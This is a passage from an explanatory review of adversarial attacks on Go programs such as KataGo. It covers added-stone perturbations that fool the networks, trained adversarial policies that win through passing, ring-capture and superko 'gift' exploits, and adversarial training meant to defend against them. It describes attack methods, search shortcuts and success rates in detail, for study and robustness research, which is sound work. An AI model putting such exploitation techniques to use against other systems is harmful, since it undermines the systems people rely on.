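The perturbation is therefore small in the number of moves it adds and in its effect on the right answer, but not in how much it changes the information the network receives. It is more like an irrelevant sentence at the end of a text, which a reader can see but should ignore, than like faint noise in a photograph.

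### Whether a network can certify the right answer

All the conditions depend on the examiner's estimates, and KataGo's can be badly wrong. Husna and Müller compared KataGo with an exact solver for Go endgames. With a strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of the 22 original puzzles. The success rate rose with more visits at first but then fell, and KataGo still failed some puzzles at 102,400 visits. In the puzzle where K1 is the only winning move, KataGo estimated White's chances at below 40% for every move. White can force a win, so this error is larger than the 0.5 that counts as a failure in a value attack.

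These puzzles are unusually hard because half a point decides them. KataGo did much better in easier endgames, keeping the win in about 91% of its games against the solver from one set of positions and in all of its games from another.

Programs of this type may also be less reliable in unusual positions. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program for Connect Four and compared its moves with those of an exact solver. The moves matched in 78.5% of cases when the program played whole games, but in only 59% of positions reached by random moves. The second figure comes from 56 positions, and the program was far less developed than KataGo. The result is still a reason for caution, because positions with meaningless moves added are also unusual.

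An examiner's errors can bias the results either way. If the target makes the same mistake as the examiner, the attack misses a real failure. A commenter on the blog post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* reports that current Go networks all badly misjudge the same positions, so this probably happens. The attack can also record a failure that did not occur if both programs misjudge the original position and only the target judges the altered one correctly.

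A network's estimate does not strictly prove that an answer is correct, but it is good evidence when the mistake is obvious. An amateur can see without KataGo that E1 captures a large group. The estimate is weaker evidence when the mistake is too subtle for a person to confirm.

Proving who wins a whole game is not feasible on a full board, which has 361 points, because Kharma and Schintke's solutions cover boards of at most 30. But proofs about part of the board are possible. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025), by Shih, Wu and colleagues, including two of Lan's co-authors, studies two programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. Each proof comes with a set of points called a relevance zone, and the group survives in every position with the same stones inside that zone. The better program solved 83 of 106 problems on a full-sized board within five minutes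 each.

Such a proof could replace the examiner for part of the task. If both added stones lie outside the zone, they provably do not affect whether the group survives. The proof does not show who wins, though, because saving a group can require giving up too much. In one problem, the faster program saved the group with a move that the textbook rejects because it leaves less territory.

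## Searching for Go positions that fool the network, and the results

Lan and colleagues attacked whole games rather than single positions. They counted an attack as successful if they could turn at least one position in the game into an adversarial example, because one bad move can be enough to lose. They tried adding one stone first, and added two only if that failed.

Testing every possibility would take far too long. A game has about 300 positions with about 150 legal moves in each, and the examiner needs 800 visits to check each one, with about one network evaluation per visit. Finding the meaningless moves would therefore take about 300 × 150 × 800 = 36 million network evaluations per game. The attack must then try the meaningless moves in pairs, which gives about 600,000 altered positions in an average game. Running the examiner on all of them would take another 480 million evaluations.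 Two shortcuts reduce the computation.

### Working backwards from the end of the game

If an extra stone matters late in the game, it probably would have mattered earlier too. A stone that gains territory at move 200 does so because neither player has settled that area yet, and the area was usually just as unsettled at move 199. The attack therefore starts from the final position and works backwards, keeping a list of the meaningful moves it has found.

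Lan and colleagues prove this rule under a few assumptions. Suppose White has just moved, and an extra black stone would raise Black's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.80. If White's move was the best available both with and without the extra stone, it didn't change Black's chance in either case. Black's chance was therefore 0.60 without the stone and 0.80 with it before White moved, so the stone already mattered. The proof also assumes that the order of moves makes no difference and that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

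These assumptions hold in most positions but not all. For example, if White's last move was a blunder that left a gap in White's territory, a black stone in the gap may matter only after the blunder. The published pseudocode therefore rechecks each candidate move in every position with a quick evaluation, and runs the examiner's full search only when the quick result contradicts the list. This saves a lot of computation, but it means the attack can include an unlisted move based on the quick evaluation alone. The final test applies the full search only to the altered position as a whole, so two stones that matter separately but cancel each other out could occasionally pass.

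### A filter that saves running the examiner

A value attack with two stones works like this, where η is the size of error that counts as a failure:

1. Start with the last position of the game. Run the examiner and the victim on it, and skip it if their estimates differ by more than 0.15.
2. List the meaningless moves for each colour.
3. For each pair of one black and one white move from the list, build the altered position and run the victim on it.
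4. Discard the altered position if the victim's new estimate is less than η − 0.1 away from the examiner's estimate for the *original* position.
5. Run the examiner on each altered position that remains. Stop if the victim is wrong by at least η and the examiner's own estimate has changed by at most 0.1.
6. If no pair succeeds, go back one position and repeat.

Step 4 needs no new run of the examiner, and it never discards a successful attack. In a success, the victim's estimate v(s′) is at least η away from the examiner's new estimate V(s′), which is itself at most 0.1 away from the old one, V(s). So

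|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1

With η = 0.5, the victim's estimate must end up at least 0.4 away from the examiner's original estimate. Suppose the examiner's estimate for the original position is 0.90 and the victim's is 0.88, which is close enough for the attack to go ahead. The table shows what happens to three altered positions.

| Victim's new estimate | Distance from 0.90 | Examiner's new estimate | Result |
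|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | not needed | discarded by the filter |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 | fails, because the error is only 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | succeeds, with an error of 0.55 |

Policy attacks use a similar filter. If the victim chooses a new move on the altered board, the attack first checks whether that move would have been bad on the original board. Only if so does it run the examiner on the altered board.

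The filter discards more than 99% of the altered positions. In value attacks on KataGo's network with η = 0.5, the attack ran the victim 6,152 times per game on average, but the examiner only 68 times. This took about 60,000 network evaluations, compared with 4.9 million if the examiner had checked every altered position that the victim evaluated. From the number of runs, Lan and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 80 times in this case and more than 100 times in most others. They did not time a complete brute-force search.

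### Results on networks without search

Lan and colleagues attacked four open-source programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo (Facebook's replication of AlphaZero) and CGI, which comes from a research group that included Lan. They used 99 games. Nineteen were games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself in training, and the other 80 came in equal numbers from four sources:

- AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program
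- AlphaGo Master against human champions
- finals of the LG Cup, an international tournament
- finals of the Asian TV Cup, which has much shorter thinking times.

The first results table covers the bare networks. Each cell gives the share of games in which the attack succeeded with one stone, then with two.

| Program | Value, η = 0.5 | Value, η = 0.7 | Policy, η = 0.5 | Policy, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
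| KataGo | 99% / 100% | 86% / 94% | 70% / 92% | 55% / 82% |
| Leela Zero | 90% / 98% | 70% / 84% | 92% / 97% | 75% / 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% / 100% | 65% / 87% | 93% / 97% | 77% / 88% |
| CGI | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 87% / 96% | 75% / 89% |

Adding one stone was often enough to fool a network. In one amateur game, it changed the network's estimate of the chance of winning by more than 0.9. Even when Lan and colleagues raised η to 0.9, adding two stones fooled KataGo's value output in 62% of games and its policy output in 48%.

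These are percentages of games, and a game counts as a successful attack even if the network handles nearly all of its altered positions correctly. Policy attacks on KataGo with η = 0.5 tried about 128,000 altered positions per game on average. Value attacks on CGI needed only about 40, so CGI's value output was much easier to fool than KataGo's policy. The two attacks had similar success rates, at 100% and 92%.

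Lan and colleagues rank Leela Zero's value output as the most robust, followed by those of ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI, although KataGo was the strongest program. KataGo's policy was clearly the most robust, which matches its playing strength. Part of that lead may reflect mistakes that the attack missed because the examiner made them too.

### Why the choice of games matters

Success rates also depended on who had played the games. The next table averages the two-stone results over all four programs, with η = 0.7, and adds a set of amateur games from the Fox Go server.

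| Games | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against itself | 89% | 82% |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 95% | 94% |
| AlphaGo Master against human champions | 81% | 80% |
| LG Cup finals | 95% | 96% |
| Asian TV Cup finals | 95% | 88% |
| Amateurs on Fox | 94% | 87% |

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against human players. Lan and colleagues suspected that such one-sided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious and few moves could change that. To test this, they had KataGo's large network play a smaller, much weaker one, and varied how many visits the weaker side used. When the weaker side had only five visits per move, attacks on KataGo's network seldom worked, and the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. The success rates rose as the weaker side used more visits and the games became closer. A success rate therefore depends on the games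 as well as the network, so rates from different sets of games are not directly comparable.

Allowing meaningless moves outside settled territory made policy attacks easier. With η = 0.7 and no territory rule, two stones fooled KataGo's policy in every game from the four sets tested. Under the rule, the share was 80% to 100%, depending on the set. The two-stone value attack did no better without the rule.

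### Results against tree search

A program normally searches before it moves, so it matters more whether search corrects these errors. Lan and colleagues tested this only on KataGo and only on the 19 AlphaGo Zero games, because searching every altered position is slow. They set η to 0.5.

| Visits per move | Value, one / two stones | Policy, one / two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bare network) | 100% / 100% | 84% / 100% |
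| 5 | 89% / 95% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 89% / 95% | 95% / 100% |
| 25 | 84% / 89% | 79% / 100% |
| 50 | 53% / 58% | 21% / 68% |

With 50 visits, two stones fooled KataGo's value estimate in 11 of the 19 games (58%) and made KataGo play a losing move in 13 (68%). The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but that figure matches the value attack.

Very small searches gave little protection. The one-stone policy attack did better against 5 visits than against the bare network, though by only three games. Its success rate fell most between 25 and 50 visits, from 79% to 21%.

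The table stops at 50 visits, far below the 800 that the examiner used. Lan and colleagues defend the low limit by pointing out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was already superhuman with 50 visits. If the trend continued, a few hundred visits might stop nearly all the attacks, although one of the paper's examples fooled a program using 100. More search does not always help. In one of Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles, it made KataGo abandon a winning move.

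The computation required is the obvious obstacle to testing more visits. In the policy test with 50 visits, the attack ran the victim about 90,000 times per game and the examiner about 42,000 times. Its shortcuts therefore saved only about half of the examiner runs that brute force would have needed, and the total was still roughly 38 million network evaluations per game.

### Whether people recognise the mistakes

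An attack that searches hundreds of thousands of positions for disagreements between victim and examiner will also tend to find positions that the *examiner* gets wrong. Lan and colleagues therefore showed 100 random examples from all their experiments to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu (a fairly strong club player), 3 dan and 5 dan (both stronger).

The amateurs first saw the original board and the added stones. After thinking briefly, they could confirm that the change was meaningless in 90% of the examples, and they came to agree about the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. In the policy examples, they also saw the victim's move before and after the change, and had to say whether the new move turned a win into a loss. They recognised the mistake in all of the examples from bare networks, but in only 70% of those from programs that used search.

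The abstract also misstates this result. It says that 90% of the examples made the program play an obviously inferior move, but in the experiment, 90% was the share of changes that the amateurs quickly recognised as meaningless.

The result for bare networks is strong evidence that the mistakes are real. It does not show that the amateurs would have played better in the same position, since comparing two given moves is easier than finding the right one. Lan and colleagues say the figure is lower for programs with search because search avoids the clearest mistakes and leaves subtler ones. In one example, White should save a group of stones but plays elsewhere. The group then dies, but a person has trouble foreseeing this. Some of the unrecognised 30% could also be errors by the examiner, and the test gives no way to tell these from mistakes too subtle for amateurs.

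### Reliance on the last move

Lan and colleagues attributed many of the successful policy attacks to the programs' reliance on the last move, since the attack adds a pointless move as the last one.

A chess player had measured a similar effect four years earlier. Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, gave the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, the same position with and without the preceding moves. Black could win White's queen by moving a bishop to b4. With the history, the network gave this move a probability of 19.3%, and without it only 0.31%. Black had just moved a knight to protect b4, and Cooke suspected that the network looks for moves to squares that a player has just protected. Two further tests fitted this idea:

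| Black's previous move | Does it protect b4? | Probability of the bishop move, with history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | Yes | 19.3% | 0.31% |
| Pawn to a5 | Yes | 18.4% | 0.74% |
| Knight to g6 | No | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Another participant in the discussion objected that removing the history was bound to do harm, because the network had always trained with it. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a measure of how useful history is. But the result still shows how strongly the recent moves can affect the policy, and in this case they pointed to the right move.

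In a passage reprinted in Hoffmann's thread, KataGo's developer says this reliance usually does little damage because most lines that contain a bad move are ones the program will reject during its search anyway, so poor estimates there matter less. The attack gets around this by putting the pointless moves before the position where the search begins. Every line the search examines then has those moves in its history, at least until newer moves push them out of the input.

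Lan and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They ran the network a second time on the same stones, but changed the order of the last few moves so that a different one came last. They then averaged the two policies:

p_r(a|s) = ( p(a|s) + p(a|s̄) ) / 2

Here s̄ is the position with the move order changed, and the method applies only if the new order is legal. Suppose the right move is E1. With the pointless move last, the network gives E1 a probability of 0.02 and the losing move E11 0.60. With a real move last, it gives E1 0.80 and E11 0.05. The averages are 0.41 for E1 and 0.325 for E11, so the program plays E1. If the second run had given E1 only 0.50, E1's average would have been 0.26, and the program would still have played E11.

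On the 19 AlphaGo Zero games, averaging cut the success rate of the one-stone policy attack on KataGo's bare network from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Both attacks succeeded less often than against KataGo with 25 visits, although averaging runs the network only twice. But the two-stone attack still worked in 17 games, so averaging removes only a small part of the weakness. Lan and colleagues do not report how averaging affects the program's strength in ordinary games, where the order of recent moves carries useful information.

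### A second game, with a program as the judge

Lan and colleagues also tried the attack on NoGo, a game played like Go except that captures are illegal and a player who cannot move loses. They used a 9 by 9 board and dropped the rule about settled territory. They attacked the bare network of an AlphaZero-style program and used the same program with 800 visits as the examiner.

NoGo has no human experts, so a weaker program replaced the amateurs. It used an older form of tree search without a neural network and had lost all 1,000 of its games against the victim. In 10 of 20 games, the attack found a position in which the victim chose a losing move and the weaker program could confirm the mistake. The rate is lower than for Go, but each success had to pass an extra test, and there were only about 10,000 altered positions per game to choose from. The search was 307 times faster than brute force.

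The NoGo result is useful because the judge didn't use a network, which might have shared the victim's learned weaknesses. It also suggests that the problem isn't specific to Go or to the territory rule, although both games use similar boards and the victims had similar designs.

### From an altered position to a real game

The attack finds positions that fool a program, but it gives an opponent no way to reach them. After the last real move it is the victim's turn, so the victim must make the first of the two added moves, either by placing a pointless stone or by passing. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who could force a program to do this could win more easily, for example by making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a game to these positions. They suggest training an opponent to do so, and using their examples to test how well Go programs generalise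 and to train better ones. Wang and colleagues did train opponents that win by legal moves alone, but did not start from these examples.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack on newer networks. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes tests of KataGo's December 2023 network, but those tests used trained opponents instead of added stones. Lan and colleagues searched separately for each program, so their results don't show whether the same stones would fool several programs.

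The closest recent experiment was designed to measure how tense a position is, not to fool the network. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) add a stone at a random empty point and record how KataGo's prediction of who will own each point changes. If two parts of the board tend to respond together, they treat those parts as connected, and they use the connections to measure tension. They take KataGo's response as a guide to how the stone really affects the position. The earlier attacks suggest that some responses could be errors of the network, but the effect on their measure is probably small, because they average over many random stones and the stones that badly mislead a network are rare.

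A newer network design has done better on ladders, a different weakness, in which one player chases a string across the board by threatening to capture it on every move. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests how well networks read them. The researchers froze each trained network, added an output that predicts whether the string escapes, and trained only that output. On 166,500 test ladders, networks that included Transformer blocks did significantly better than purely convolutional ones. In the conference version of their paper, Lan and colleagues distinguish ladder mistakes from their own examples, because programs misread ladders in ordinary positions, whereas their attack starts from positions the program handles well. A network that reads ladders better might therefore still be vulnerable to meaningless stones.

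## Beating Go programs with legal moves alone, 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, the same month as Lan and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described a program that beat KataGo using only legal moves, without anyone altering the board. The 2023 conference version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, described two ways of winning. KataGo either ends the game too early or lets the attacker capture a huge group of stones that a beginner could have saved.

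### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

The method follows the one Gleave and colleagues had used on simulated robots. KataGo's weights stay fixed, and the attacker's network learns from games against it. In self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves because it plays both sides. Here the attacker trains only on data from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

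The attacker's tree search resembles the one that Timbers and colleagues used:

1. On its own turns in the tree, it picks the move with the highest Q + U, as AlphaZero does, using its own network.
2. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network and draws a reply at random according to the policy output.
3. It updates the averages, counting only finished games and positions where it is the attacker's turn.

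Suppose the attacker can set a trap, and KataGo's policy network gives a probability of 0.9 to the reply that falls into it and 0.1 to the reply that refutes it. A search that assumes the best reply would give the trap a value of zero, but the attacker's search gives it 90% because it uses the network's probabilities to predict the reply.

The first version of the method requires only gray-box access, but it models KataGo as playing without search and so underestimates its strength. A second version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This predicts KataGo's replies much better, but against a KataGo that uses 4,096 visits it takes about 4,096 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the first version and used the second only in some tests.

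The attacker starts with random weights and would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first plays older, weaker KataGo networks and moves on to a stronger one after winning more than half its games. It also learns from its defeats, because its network, like KataGo's, has to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game.

### The passing exploit

The first attacker to succeed took a small corner of the board, left the rest to KataGo, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones stayed on the board, and KataGo lost nearly all its territory because of them.

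Suppose Black, the attacker, holds a corner worth 90 points and has 10 stones scattered elsewhere. White, KataGo, has 60 stones, and the remaining 201 points are empty and connect to both colours. Black scores 100 and White scores 66.5, including a komi of 6.5, so White loses by 33.5 points. If White had first captured the ten scattered stones, it would have owned all 271 points outside the corner and won by 187.5.

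This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search, which Wang and colleagues rate as a weak professional. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo typically predicted a win by about 135 points, but the next pass would end the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

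Without search, KataGo's networks lost games to simple programs. An older network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when passing would win. The newest network did better against such opponents, but still lost almost half its games as Black to one that played at random around the edge.

Search mostly removes the problem, and it takes less search than the first version of the paper suggested. That version reported a 54% win rate against KataGo with 64 visits, a level it described as about as strong as the best human players. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's creator David Wu could not reproduce this result and found that even a tiny search stopped the losing passes. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. With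 the compute-intensive search, the attacker won 87.8% of games against 8 visits but only 8% against 16. Wu was therefore nearly right, and the claim about near-superhuman play did not hold for this exploit.

### The dispute over the scoring rule

Many Go players thought KataGo had not really lost. By human scoring, which removes dead stones first, it was far ahead. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on a Go server's forum, one player wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". Lan and colleagues made the same objection, arguing that Tromp-Taylor scoring should begin only after all dead stones have been captured, and that "based on realistic judgments" the attacker still loses to KataGo.

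Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with. The rules varied from game to game during training, and the network received them as input. The ruleset used in the experiments was the most common, although Wu put its share of training games at only a few per cent, or 10% to 20% including nearly identical rulesets. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily to please human opponents.

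Much of the argument on LessWrong was about KataGo's rule for removing dead stones. The rule removes them only inside areas whose surrounding stones provably can't be captured, even if their owner never defends them. One critic argued that KataGo had therefore trained under a more forgiving rule than the one under which it lost. The critic withdrew the objection after checking the example games, because KataGo's surrounding stones did not meet that condition and it would have lost under its training rules too. Another participant accepted this but pointed out that the positions closely resemble ones in which passing is safe, and that KataGo may have seen very few positions in training where passing is dangerous.

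The evidence supports Wang and colleagues' narrow claim that the network was wrong about the result under the rules it had been given. But the mistake is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays Go as people understand it, since its pass was reasonable under human scoring. In *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, the researchers call its safety under human rules "largely a lucky coincidence", because nothing in its training referred to how people score.

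The researchers then made the dispute irrelevant by patching KataGo to block early passes. The patched program may pass only if it has no legal move left outside territory that is provably its own. The old attacker lost all 1,600 games against it, which confirms that passing had caused the earlier defeats. The patch weakens KataGo in a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, because the right move there is often to pass and the patched program has to play. One later attacker learned to win this way, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo. The main attacker, retrained from scratch, learned to beat both versions.

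### A cyclic attack on the board

The new attacker wins by capturing a loop of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside until the loop has too few liberties to survive.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. The attacker plays White, and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits and the passing patch.

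| Move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 | White has opened with poor moves, and KataGo already gives itself a chance of over 90%. |
| 20 | White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards it is dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges and leaves KataGo the centre. |
| 74 | White begins to use the "dead" stones to encircle the Black stones around them. This takes more than 100 moves, and many of White's moves go unanswered. |
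| 189 | White closes the trap. Until now one simple move would have saved the ring and won the game for Black. |
| about 298 | The game ends, after another 109 moves in which Black has no way back. |

In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The network's errors in the positions that search reaches therefore do not cancel out, so search helps less than one might expect.

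Wu suspects that the error comes from how the network counts liberties. Information passes from stone to stone along a connected group, and in a ring it can return to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected this.

To test whether the ring shape itself matters, the researchers took a position from a real game and broke the ring by switching the colour of one stone. The surrounded group was lost either way, the best moves stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. Two or three groups of values in the network's 26th layer also changed across the whole board. Those values did not stand out when the researchers altered a position whose ring was already broken. This is good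 evidence that the network reacts to the closed loop, but it does not show that the network counts liberties twice.

After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was beating KataGo's network without search by capturing large groups of many shapes. KataGo usually made the decisive mistake just before the capture, so these traps were too shallow to work against a program that searches. Rings became the attacker's main method only at around 270 million steps, and it didn't win reliably against KataGo with 4,096 visits until near 500 million.

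### Win rates against more search

The finished attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bare network) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (bare network) | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than any human player at 4,096 visits in ordinary games. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on a fast home computer. The last two rates come from 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more, but the attack clearly still works.

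More search helps KataGo. Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, identified KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker adapted after training against more search. In its wins against 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture on average, up from about six in the earlier games. In five positions from games the attacker won against a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

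Lan and colleagues' attack and the passing exploit both became less effective when the victim used a modest amount of search, but neither result is much evidence of what an attacker can do when it trains against a victim that searches.

Training the attacker took about 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Both percentages may be slightly too high because the estimate for KataGo is a minimum. The attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but its games took more computation on average because KataGo searched deeply in many of them.

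### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also matched the attacker against two other programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These wins are significant because even the best human players almost never beat these programs, but the attack transferred weakly. The attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it kept predicting moves that they did not play. In an online discussion, Tony Wang explains that modelling the other programs correctly would have taken a lot of extra programming and might not have helped.

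Pelrine did much better by studying the attacker's games and then playing the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot unconnected with the team, the strongest then available on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. And he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Others have since repeated the attack on more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Fine Art.

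The difference suggests that the programs share the weakness, but that the trained attacker had learned to exploit it against KataGo's particular style of play, while Pelrine could adjust when an opponent replied differently. The shared weakness also means that an attacker can beat a program without access to it, if a similar program is available to learn from.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a commentary on these results, argues that strong people now beat the strongest programs, which is true of people who know the trick. In ordinary play KataGo remained far ahead of them, so whether it is superhuman depends on whether the word refers to average or worst-case performance. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained attacker could beat the updated networks too.

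### The attacker is a weak player

To check that the attacker was not simply better at Go, Wang and colleagues had a novice co-author play against it. The novice beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the earlier passing attacker overwhelmingly. They also let the public play the cyclic attacker on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

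The attacker thus beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the attacker. However, the attacker's search treated its human opponents as copies of KataGo, which probably made it play worse against them. The researchers doubt that modeling people more accurately would have helped much, since the attacker did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

The attacker's losses to KataGo also show its limits. In all ten lost games that Pelrine examined, it had produced a ring or something close to one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but played elsewhere. One cause was that it modeled KataGo as a player without search, so it predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for another move.

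### Is this an adversarial example?

An image attack starts from a normal picture and uses the victim's gradient to change it slightly. The attack on KataGo has no equivalent starting point. By the time the attacker captures KataGo's ring of stones, the board holds well over a hundred stones, KataGo has played half the moves, and no position from an ordinary game differs from this one by only a few stones. The attack also doesn't use KataGo's gradient. Training changes only the attacker's own weights, using KataGo's replies and the results of the games. PGD needs a few dozen steps for each new image, while this attack needs one very long training run, after which the attacker can play any number of games.

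These games are not adversarial examples under the strict definition, because Lan and colleagues' conditions all compare an altered position with an original, and these games have no original. One could add that good players also win by leading opponents into positions they misjudge, which is not usually called an adversarial attack.

The argument for counting the Go attacks as adversarial examples starts from the purpose of the small change in an image attack. Keeping the change small guarantees that the right answer stays the same and that the input is not just a hard one. In Go, the rules settle who won, and a novice's victories over the attacker show that it is not hard for people to beat. Both kinds of attack optimise for inputs where a particular network's output is badly wrong. These similarities seem enough to treat the two as the same kind of failure, though "adversarial policy"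 is the more exact name for the attacker.

The single-stone changes to ring positions come closer to the strict definition, because they leave the winner and the best moves unchanged but greatly shift the network's evaluation. However, Wang and colleagues chose those few positions by hand to study the network, and did not measure how often such a change works.

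## Attempts to make Go programs robust, 2022 to the present

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of training a Go program to stop the cyclic attack. There was good reason to expect success, since a beginner can learn the defense in a minute and a program far stronger than any human ought to be able to learn it too. The defense is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

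Image classifiers and language models still struggle to match people on ordinary inputs, while Go programs play far better than people on average. An attacker in Go can choose from only a few hundred legal moves each turn. In principle, robustness need not make a program weaker, because a program that played perfectly would have no weakness to exploit. The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop, and the programs that had lost to it were not designed to be robust.

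### What counts as robust in Go

An image network is robust if no change within a fixed limit, such as 8/255, alters its answer. Go has no such limit, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures:

- *Human robustness*: an ordinary player could not take over from the program for a few moves and reliably turn a loss into a win. An all-knowing observer chooses when the player steps in, but the player gets no hints and has to win on purpose, not by luck.
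- *Training-compute robustness*: the least computation that anyone needs to train an opponent that wins a given share of games, using no more computation per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since a cheaper attack may exist. For a 50% win rate, the limit is at most the cost of training the program itself, because a copy of it would win half the games.
- *Inference-compute robustness*: how quickly the program wins more games as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers let the program play a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is poor at correcting this kind of mistake.

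### KataGo's training on ring positions

Ordinary self-play rarely produces rings, so since December 2022 KataGo's training has included some self-play games that start with a cyclic attack already under way. At first these made up 0.08% of the games and started from handmade positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players found more ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

Adversarial training worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo's network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The undefended network had lost every such game. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the new network when that network searched with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when it searched with 100,000. The attacker now built its rings in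 the middle of a side instead of in a corner.

The same thing happened with later networks. The last column of the table gives the attacker's total training cost as a share of KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
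| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised the original attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The win rate depends heavily on how much KataGo searches, as the table shows.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network to its training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

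That last round of training took 293 days of computation on a single graphics processor, less than 1% of the 41,511 days used to train the KataGo network. The 9% in the table also includes the computation used to train the earlier attackers from which this one was developed. Someone who already has an attacker can therefore update it with relatively little computation. The win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training.

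The training made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, while the best attacker against the May 2024 network won 75%. The retrained attacker of December 2023 also built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, which suggests that fewer versions of the attack still worked.

### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits the rule against repeating a position, known as superko. It goes like this:

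1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, although the attacker can capture the pair.
2. The attacker captures both stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would normally take that one stone back. But this would recreate the position from before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. One of the attacker's groups, which had been dead, comes back to life.

KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if it could recapture. Its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden move is still two moves away.

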